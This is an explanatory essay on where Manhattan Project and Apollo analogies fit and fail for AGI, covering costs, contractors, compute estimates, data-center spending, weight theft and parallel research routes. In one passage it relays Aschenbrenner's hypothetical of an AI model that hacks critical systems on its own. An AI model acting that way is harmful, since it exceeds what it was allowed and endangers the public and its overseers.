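# Where Manhattan Project and Apollo analogies fit and fail for AGI

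## The two projects and the comparison with AGI

The Manhattan Project was the secret United States Army program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Apollo program, run by NASA, the American civilian space agency, put the first people on the Moon in July 1969. Both took a noticeable share of the nation's money and skilled labor, and both reached their goal in under a decade. For some years, politicians, officials and AI researchers have cited them as models for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or as a preview of how governments will end up building it.

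AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, and people already dispute whether current systems qualify. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. Those firms depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

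### The projects and what they cost

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge research on uranium. He set up a small committee, but it achieved little until British calculations persuaded officials that a bomb was feasible. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in 1942, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. The project tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. In August American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered within days. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the work.

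Apollo was a response to the Soviet lead in spaceflight. Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space in April 1961, and in May President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on July 20, 1969. Five more crews landed after them, the last in December 1972. In all, 400,000 people worked on the program, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013).

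The most useful single source on the two projects' funding is the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which treats both projects in the same way.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo program |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1942–1946 | Fiscal years 1960–1973 |
| Total cost, dollars of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
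| Total cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Published estimates of Apollo's share of GDP differ. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) also gives about 0.4 percent for each program, but calls this an annual figure when it was the peak. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for the Apollo years. The Apollo figure is higher because it counts all of NASA's funding. In fiscal 1966, Apollo's $3.0 billion was 2.2 percent of federal spending. NASA as a whole received roughly 4.4 percent at its 1966 peak, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. That is about $6 billion, twice Apollo's share, which accounts for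 the difference between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of GDP.

The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total for 1966 at only $4.5 billion, which would be 0.6 percent of GDP, so it is probably using a narrower measure of the agency's budget. It also dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but 1944 or 1945 fits much better, because a sum equal to both 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP implies that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP.

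Apollo's total cost depends on what is counted. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* gives $20.6 billion for spacecraft, rockets, development and operations, $25.8 billion with ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and $28 billion with the preparatory Gemini flights and robotic probes. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the total was $25.4 billion, which The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* calls the most authoritative figure. The $19.4 billion in the table is at the low end, but it should be used with the 0.4 percent because both come from the same count of Apollo alone. The 0.8 percent applies only to NASA as a whole.

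### What people mean by the comparison

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI can mean several different things. Often they mainly want to convey urgency. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) records that Chris Wright, the US Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The economic historian Adam Tooze noted in the *Financial Times* in October 2026 that the Trump White House has also linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project.

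Others use the comparison to describe a level of spending and a way of organizing the work. Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, in which the private sector pools its AI resources and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Based on 2025 GDP, matching the Manhattan Project's peak share would take about $122 billion a year, and matching NASA's would take about $244 billion. They calculated that such a project could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimate assumes ample political support and no war that interrupts the supply of chips, and they don't present it as a recommendation or a prediction.

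The analogy can also mean a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked in 2024 for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticizes the US government for now treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Another meaning is secrecy, on which the two projects differed. Apollo had urgency, money, a central agency and a rival, but NASA did most of its work in public view. So a person can consistently favor Manhattan-scale spending and oppose Manhattan-style secrecy. Berg and Ho leave the degree of secrecy open.

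### Who draws it and who rejects it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Manhattan Project to forecast how the government will respond to AGI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, but the government acted suddenly once most scientists believed a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner expects a similar slow start and sudden response with AI, perhaps after a model hacks critical systems on its own or helps a novice make a bioweapon.

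Aschenbrenner's case for a state project rests on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which he expects soon after AGI. He argues that no private company can protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also doubts that competing firms would slow down together if safety tests gave ambiguous results. He does not expect literal nationalization, and thinks a set of defense contracts, or a joint venture between the government, the AI firms and the companies that own the data centers, is more likely. This would still resemble the Manhattan Project, where industrial contractors were also essential. But the AI firms have millions of customers, while the bomb had only one. The dates he gave have not yet passed, and as of October 2026 the leading developers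 are still private companies.

Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a national program but think Aschenbrenner chose the wrong precedent. They see AGI as a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that wins the contest merely by existing, and conclude that the country that applies it most widely will gain most. They argue that secret military development would concentrate power and lose the public's trust, as nuclear energy did through its association with weapons. They think it would also provoke a building race with China, which is very good at large infrastructure. They instead propose a public, civilian-led program in the style of Apollo, covering education, health care, safety research, shared data, energy supply and diplomacy with China.

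The disagreement is about what AGI will mostly be used for. Aschenbrenner grants that it has civilian uses but replies that nuclear technology did too. He expects national security to dominate at first and commerce to follow, much as Boeing built bombers before it built the 707 airliner. That order is already in doubt, since AI firms were selling their models to the public before any government project existed. Chessen and Martell's proposal has a different weakness. It borrows Apollo's openness and good reputation but not the feature that made Apollo manageable, which was a single goal that anyone could check. Their program has at least seven goals, and some of them, such as wide adoption across the economy, have no end point.

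Some writers object to making such comparisons at all. Wellerstein complained in 2013 that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity or nutritional supplements. Using Google's archive of digitized books, he found that such phrases were rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. He argued that people who use them forget what the project was like. It cost five times the $400 million its planners had guessed, its purpose shifted from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, and secrecy kept nearly everyone from debating either change. Wellerstein allowed one exception, for a threat on the scale of a Nazi atomic bomb. Many advocates of an AGI project believe they face such a threat, so they would have to meet that standard, and his essay doesn't show that they fail to.

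The fullest list of differences dates from 2019. In Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the argument runs as follows:

- The basic physics was complete before the project began, whereas nobody understands the principles behind intelligence.
- The bomb was a tightly defined problem, and after the first test everyone knew it had worked. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognize AGI.
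- Refugees from Europe and wartime mobilization had gathered the best physicists under one authority. AI experts work for competing firms.
- No other technical project had money on that scale.
- Fear of Hitler drove the people who did the work.

Martin and Halina see one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, and they treat it as a warning. The project succeeded in building the bomb, but the scientists who built it could not control its use, and a group at the University of Chicago argued in vain against dropping it on Japan. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have as little say over how their work is used. They think the electrical grid is a better precedent for AI, because private companies built it piecemeal and it needed regulation before it could work at large scale.

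Part of this list has become outdated in the past seven years. Martin and Halina put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and saw nothing comparable in AI. By mid-2025, Berg and Ho valued the AI training hardware in the United States at around $99 billion, most of it privately owned. The difference in urgency has narrowed too. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that leading AI scientists signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The points about the goal, divided expertise and prior science have held up better, although critics draw different lessons from the last. The National Interest (2025) argues that the bomb came out of decades of publicly funded research and openness among allies, and that a government pursuing powerful AI should copy those decades rather than the three-year rush at the end.

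Almost every recent criticism notes that private firms lead AI development. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, judges that it is already too late for governments to monopolize the technology. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. They find one real similarity, that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large model). The similarity ends once the product exists, because a thief or a customer can copy a model but not a warhead. An October 2026 column in Mint calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb's development and supervised all of it.

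Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, although that harm would depend on what malicious users later do with the model. Aschenbrenner shares her worry about lone decision-makers, but he concludes that the government should take charge of a race, while Gibbons wants to gain time for the government to deal with the dangers.

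In *Against historic normalization*, a commentary on his *Financial Times* article, Tooze (2026) objects that the comparison comforts people. He observes that popular historical parallels tend to have happy endings: the Allies won the war, and the nuclear arms race stayed under control. The parallel with the bomb also leaves out political economy, he argues, because today's main actors are businessmen with large conflicts of interest whose projects depend on Wall Street. He repeats a colleague's remark that Roosevelt could have wound down the Manhattan Project without crashing the stock market. This is a strong objection to using the Manhattan Project to describe the present, but a weaker one to narrower claims, such as that one of Groves's methods would still work.

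### How to test a comparison

The Congressional Research Service faced a similar problem in 2009, when some policymakers wanted a Manhattan Project or an Apollo program for energy. It compared the two projects with federal energy research on funding, perceived threat, clarity of goal and customer. Energy research had disappointed despite costing $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than either project, though the spending was slower. The clearer differences were in the goal and the customer. The Manhattan Project had to deliver a bomb and Apollo a Moon landing, and the government was the customer for both. The energy programs had to diversify supply, protect the environment and produce something private buyers would pay for, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

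The same approach works for AGI if one takes the features of the old projects one at a time and asks what each achieved, what condition made it work, and whether that condition holds for AGI in late 2026. For example, the government was the sole customer for both projects, so Groves and NASA did not have to make a bomb or a Moon landing profitable. This arrangement worked because hardly anyone else had a use for either product. Frontier AI firms sell their products to the public and to other businesses, so this condition fails for AGI.

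## The Manhattan Project's factories and today's data centers

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories. Designing the bomb at Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, took about 4 percent. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) lists the spending at each site to the end of 1945, using figures from an official history. "Plant" in the last column probably means construction and large one-off purchases, and the rest of each sum paid for running the site.

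| Site or activity | Cost, millions of dollars | Share of total | Part of the cost that went on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – of which K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| – of which Y-12 (electromagnetic separation) | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
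| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** | **73%** |

The more familiar total of $2.2 billion includes 1946.

About 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants for making fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that explodes in a bomb. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically the same as the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. At the K-25 plant, they turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it through barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules pass through such a barrier at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of their weight. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so the lighter one passes through about 0.4 percent faster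 (√(352/349) ≈ 1.004). Because a single barrier barely enriched the uranium, they repeated the step in 2,892 stages, inside what was then the largest building in the world.

Because the plants could keep producing after the first bombs, the cost of one bomb is hard to state. The Brookings study of US nuclear weapons costs divides $20 billion (in 1996 dollars) by the four devices made during the war and gets $5 billion each. But most of that money built the plants, so a fifth bomb would have cost far less. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that he deplored his colleagues' tendency to pretend they had done the job with their own hands, since "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein thinks the need for industry also explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its physicists were not very far behind in theory, but Germany never reached industrial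 production.

Likewise, few of the project's workers were at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, shows from a once-secret personnel history that Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most, out of 125,310 at the June 1944 peak. Spending peaked two months later at $111 million a month, according to figures that Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted in reply. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 of these came before the end of the war, though some people may have been hired more than once. The total was so high because people kept leaving. Average monthly turnover among construction workers was 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge.

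Published figures for Oak Ridge's electricity use differ by a factor of about 16. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, wrote in his memoirs that the site consumed one-seventh of the power generated in the United States. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* give the same figure. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked it against the records. In August 1945, its busiest month of the war, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.9 percent of the roughly 22.7 billion the country was generating each month. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the site's share of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, which was about one-eighth. Reed is almost certainly right, because one-seventh of national generation would have been more than 4,400 megawatts, and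 the Authority's entire capacity was 2,507.

### The contractors and their terms

Groves hired large industrial companies to design and run the plants instead of leaving the work to the Army. For plutonium he wanted DuPont, a maker of chemicals and explosives that was used to designing, building and operating its own factories. DuPont was reluctant. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company's engineers spent a week reviewing the research in the autumn of 1942 and concluded that regular production in 1945 was unlikely, and possible only if every assumption turned out favorably.

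DuPont took the job in December. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to face the charge again, so they accepted a fixed fee of one dollar, gave the government all patent rights and said they would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In return, the government reimbursed every cost and protected the company against losses. DuPont also insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, which left the Chicago scientists who had invented the process in a subordinate role. The company built a reactor at Oak Ridge, then designed, built and ran the reactors and separation plants at Hanford. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it refused a plea from the Secretary of War to stay beyond October 1946.

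Three other firms did most of the work on uranium. Kellex, a subsidiary that the engineering company M. W. Kellogg created for the purpose, designed K-25. Its contract required no guarantee that the plant would work, and the two sides did not set a price until April 1944, when they agreed on $2.5 million. Union Carbide operated K-25 for its costs plus a fee that began at $75,000 a month. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated Y-12, which separated the isotopes with large magnets and used most of Oak Ridge's electricity. Many more companies made parts. Chrysler used an entire Detroit factory to make more than 3,500 of the tanks that held K-25's barriers, and it plated them with nickel because solid nickel tanks would have exhausted the national supply.

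A manufacturer would normally build a small pilot plant and learn from its faults before designing the full-size one, but the project did not have time. Gosling writes that designers had to freeze their plans while research on three unproven processes was unfinished, knowing that later findings would force changes. The result was repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting after startup. Gosling's claim that the project eliminated the pilot stage entirely is a little too strong. The Oak Ridge reactor was a pilot plant for Hanford, but the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes that work on Hanford began only six months after ground was broken at Oak Ridge, too soon to learn much from it. K-25 was a bigger gamble because, as the Nuclear Museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014) records, the plant was one-third complete before Kellex had a suitable barrier to put in it.

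These companies probably would not have taken such chances with their own money. The government covered their costs whether or not the plants worked, and it wanted a bomb badly enough to accept wasted spending.

### Who pays for the plants now

Frontier AI also depends on large plants, a great deal of power and scarce equipment. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, gives the example of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which is building data centers around Memphis with power on the scale of a gigawatt (a billion watts) for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. The power lines into wartime Oak Ridge could carry 0.31 gigawatts.

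But the ownership is quite different. DuPont would not begin until the government promised to bear any losses. The companies building AI data centers mostly use their own or their investors' money and expect to keep the profits.

They can do this partly because a data center is more flexible than K-25, which could only separate isotopes and had only one customer. The same AI chips can train models of different designs and answer paying customers' requests between training runs. A failed training run wastes months of computing time but leaves the building and the chips intact. In 1942 there was a strong argument that only a government could take the risk of building a plant like K-25. That argument is weak for AI at present, but it would become stronger if sales fell far short of what the data centers cost.

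### How much computing a national project could buy

The estimate of a 2×10²⁹ FLOP training run by the end of 2027, which Berg and Ho published in July 2025, rests on two calculations. For the first they took NASA's $244 billion a year, not the Manhattan Project's $122 billion, assumed three years of spending, and allowed 80 percent of it for hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, then provided about 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30 percent a year. They assumed a training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) in which the chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed. A last factor of two comes from using less precise numbers, which chips process twice as fast. The sum is:

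$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2×10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

As a check, they made a second estimate from chip supply. They projected Nvidia's revenue forward, assumed the United States would keep its share of the world's AI computing, and arrived at about $230 billion of new American hardware a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Using all of them for 100 days would give about 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Their published figure lies between the two estimates and is about 500 times the largest training run known at the time.

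The agreement between the estimates implies that Apollo-scale spending would buy roughly as much hardware as private firms were already on course to buy. This is awkward for supporters of a national project, because most of the acceleration would come from putting the chips under one organization, and little from the extra money.

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but this may be too low. They assume that an eight-chip H100 server draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. They reach 7.4 by assuming that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and by including the 40 percent utilization rate. If they used that rate to reduce the power draw, they probably reduced it too far, since a chip can run well below its theoretical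 speed and still use most of its normal power.

They nevertheless conclude that chips would run short before electricity did. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a government could direct much of it to one place. The estimated cost of the generating equipment is about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken around five years to build in the past, so the conclusion depends on the government greatly speeding up construction.

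Berg and Ho also admit that demand on this scale could raise chip prices, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large run. These experiments serve the same purpose as pilot plants in manufacturing. A government in a hurry could skip them, as Groves skipped pilot plants, but that would put the 100-day run at risk. Berg and Ho also assume there will be no war, but one could break out over Taiwan.

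### What has happened since

Spending has exceeded the historical benchmarks without any national project. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. If $122 billion is 0.4 percent of GDP, then GDP is $30.5 trillion and $725 billion is about 2.4 percent of it, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times NASA's.

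Two of the four, Amazon and Alphabet, have since raised their plans. As of July, Amazon planned to spend $220 billion this year (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*) and Alphabet $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*). Together they planned to spend at least $415 billion, slightly more than all four spent in 2025.

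Spending on AGI is much smaller than these totals. The four companies build all over the world, so comparing their capex with American GDP overstates the share. Some of the money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Much of the AI hardware earns revenue by running existing models for customers rather than training better ones. But the totals also leave out other builders, including xAI.

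Even if only a sixth of the $725 billion went on developing frontier AI in the United States, it would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and a third would match NASA's peak. So it is hard to argue that AGI lacks funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But the Manhattan Project's money came from one government and served one purpose, whereas these firms are competing with each other and have other businesses to run.

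Chip supply also looks roughly as Berg and Ho expected. Nvidia sold $89 billion of data-center products worldwide in the quarter to July 26, 2026, a rate of $356 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). If about two-thirds of that stayed in the United States, American buyers would be receiving close to the projected $230 billion a year.

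Nobody has put anything close to that much hardware in one place. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is 3.5 times what Oak Ridge drew on average in August 1945, but only about an eighth of the 7.4 gigawatts needed. A single site of that size looks unlikely by the end of 2027, which is less than 15 months away. Berg and Ho treated a single site as the hardest case, and linking several sites would ease the power problem. But a government would still have to persuade or compel rival firms to hand over their chips, which has not begun.

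### What a state project could still add

The clearest contribution a government could make is to pool the country's AI computing. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have, even with no new power plants. They think it would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. But many of those chips are serving customers, so a pooled project would have to take capacity away from businesses that now rely on AI, or leave those chips alone and accept a smaller gain. Groves never faced this choice, because K-25 had no other users.

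A government could also obtain power and land faster. When K-25 needed 14 turbine generators for its own power station, Groves used the project's priority rating to overrule the director of the Office of War Utilities. AI firms competing for turbines or grid connections can outbid one another but cannot compel suppliers to serve them first. The federal government still has some legal powers of this kind, which Berg and Ho expect a national project to use. But priority mostly changes who gets the equipment first. Unless manufacturers expand production, turbines sent to a national AI project would be unavailable to hospitals, factories or other data centers.

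Taking land as the Manhattan Project did would be harder to repeat. Under wartime law, the Army took about 59,000 acres for Oak Ridge, where more than 1,000 families lived. Most had six weeks to leave, and some had two. When a junior officer brought the governor of Tennessee a proclamation closing the area, the governor tore it up. Congress later investigated the compensation. A government that took land this way in peacetime, for data centers partly owned by private companies, could expect much stronger resistance than the Army met during a world war. Using federal land would avoid some of that resistance, and CSIS notes that the Department of Energy is considering Oak Ridge itself for AI data centers.

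Kwon and Jensen also want Army Reserve and National Guard units to help build data centers and power plants for short periods. As a senior Army planner, Kwon has an interest in finding the Army a role. Extra labor also would not help much where chips or turbines are scarce. Their security proposals are more convincing. They suggest joint teams of counterintelligence officers, signals intelligence analysts and cyber specialists to help companies understand how foreign intelligence services try to infiltrate them. A company can hire good security staff, but it cannot easily match what a government learns from spying on other governments. This help would also partly address Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen model weights, without requiring the state to own the data centers.

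### Used-up uranium and copied weights

The Manhattan Project's uranium was simpler to protect than an AI model's weights are. By 1945 more than 5,000 guards and police were patrolling Oak Ridge, according to the Nuclear Museum, and a thief would have had to carry the uranium out past them. A thief can copy model weights over a network, and the owner may not notice because the original file stays in place.

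The products also differ in how long they last. A bomb uses up its fissile material, so after Hiroshima the United States needed more uranium-235 or plutonium for every further bomb. Whoever controlled Oak Ridge and Hanford controlled the number of bombs. Training a model can take far more energy than making a bomb's uranium did. At 7.4 gigawatts for 100 days, the run that Berg and Ho describe would use about 18 billion kilowatt-hours. That is about 11 times what Y-12 used between November 1943 and July 1945, going by Reed's total. But the developer has to train the model only once. Running it does not wear out the weights, and copying them costs almost nothing.

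Data centers still matter after training, because each running copy of a model needs chips. Someone who stole the weights could run only as many copies as their hardware allowed, but they would have skipped training, the most demanding stage of production. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had to build its own reactors and separation plants after its spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb. Wellerstein cites estimates that this effort took about 600,000 people.

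## Rival routes to the bomb and the value of parallel bets

In 1942 the United States had to decide how to make the explosive for an atomic bomb before anyone knew which method would work, and it paid for several at once. Management scholars call this a parallel approach, which means backing rival technical routes to one goal and choosing between them later. The Manhattan Project became the standard example. The approach is appealing for AGI because nobody knows which methods will lead to it.

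### The routes open in 1942

Scientists were seriously studying five routes in the spring of 1942, three for separating uranium-235 and two for making plutonium:

- Electromagnetic separation sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve slightly more sharply, so collectors in different places catch the two kinds.
- Gaseous diffusion is the barrier process later used at K-25.
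- A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast cylinder, and the heavier molecules gather near the wall.
- A graphite reactor makes plutonium. Ordinary uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days, while the graphite slows the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it without sorting atoms by weight.
- A heavy-water reactor does the same job, but slows the neutrons with water that contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

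In another method, thermal diffusion, lighter uranium drifts toward the hot side of a narrow gap between a hot and a cold surface. The project's leaders had set it aside, but the physicist Philip Abelson was developing it separately for the Navy.

None of these methods was near production. A laboratory instrument with a one-microampere beam could collect about one microgram of uranium-235 in a 16-hour day, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, part of the official 1945 account. At that rate, it would have taken about 27 million years to collect the ten kilograms that British scientists had estimated would be enough for a bomb. Physicists understood the theory of gaseous diffusion well by December 1941, as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* records, but they did not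 have a working barrier.

Expert opinion was a poor guide to which route would succeed. The British report of July 1941 that did much to persuade the Americans recommended gaseous diffusion alone. It dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Three of those four later supplied material for the bombs dropped on Japan. By December 1941 American opinion favored gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, according to economist F. M. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

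### Which routes the leaders kept

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, decided in May 1942 that production planning could not wait. He asked his deputy James Conant to review every approach regardless of cost. On May 23 Conant's committee recommended pushing all of them as fast as possible, because it could not identify a front-runner. *The Manhattan Project* counts four methods, while Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* counts five, probably because the first treats both kinds of reactor as one method. Scherer reports that officials expected each of the five to cost about $100 million.

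Conant was more concerned about time than about the risk of outright failure. He told Bush that all five methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could put one of them six months or a year behind another. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his warning that anyone who discarded some of them at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously."

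The leaders soon reduced the number of routes. That autumn the laboratories competed hard for support, and the committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, but Conant talked it out of this. On November 12 a senior policy committee dropped plans for a centrifuge plant and moved gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and a plutonium reactor straight to full scale. It ranked gaseous diffusion below the first reactor and the electromagnetic plant, but above a second reactor.

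Engineers could not make a gas-tight, corrosion-resistant seal for the centrifuge, and its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing at the required speeds. *The Manhattan Project* dates the centrifuge project's cancellation to November 1942, but the Department of Energy describes limited research that continued until Groves ended it in January 1944. Scherer points out that decades later the centrifuge became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking enriched uranium. So the decision to drop it was a judgment about what could work before the war ended, and on those terms it was probably right.

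### Two failures in 1944

By spring 1944, the uranium plants were behind schedule, and neither the electromagnetic nor the gaseous diffusion process was enriching uranium enough. The project then found that its preferred plutonium bomb would not work.

That bomb was a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, creating a mass large enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos gave this design priority because ordinary guns were well understood and a gun that worked with plutonium would need only small changes to work with uranium. Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to implosion, in which conventional explosives around a plutonium core crush it. A still smaller group studied the "Super," a far more powerful bomb based on nuclear fusion, although nobody expected it to be ready during the war.

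Plutonium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and each split releases neutrons. If this happens too often, the chain reaction starts before the two pieces of plutonium have fully met, and the bomb blows itself apart with little force. Early measurements used tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor, and its atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier samples. Plutonium made in a reactor contains more plutonium-240, a heavier form that splits spontaneously much more often. By July the scientists had accepted that no gun could bring the pieces together fast enough.

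Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in about two weeks and put most of its people on implosion. The explosives had to squeeze the core evenly from every side, which nobody had done before. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, find that the experimenters lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an existing organization for the work. The laboratory froze the design around the end of February 1945, and the device tested on July 16 exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

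Implosion was a useful backup because it brought the plutonium together much faster than the gun did, so early neutrons mattered less. A second gun laboratory would have failed for the same reason as the first. Starting early also helped, because Los Alamos would have lost more than a year of research if it had begun work on implosion only in July 1944.

The uranium crisis ended differently, with the rival processes used in series. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's thermal diffusion process could enrich uranium slightly for the other plants to finish. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The new plant, S-50, began production in early 1945. At first S-50 and K-25 each fed the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, but by April the best arrangement was to send uranium through all three in turn, from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12. Doubling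 the share of uranium-235 entering Y-12 would let the magnets collect roughly twice as much of it from the same beam.

### Combining routes as well as choosing between them

Lenfle thinks later writers on parallel projects missed the importance of changing and combining routes along the way. They described a race in which a manager runs several routes and keeps the winner. The Manhattan Project worked roughly like that until mid-1944, when it reached a dead end. Its bomb design suited only uranium, which it could not enrich fast enough, and it had no design for its plutonium. It recovered by moving staff from one design to another, adding a method it had earlier rejected, and combining plants that had been competitors.

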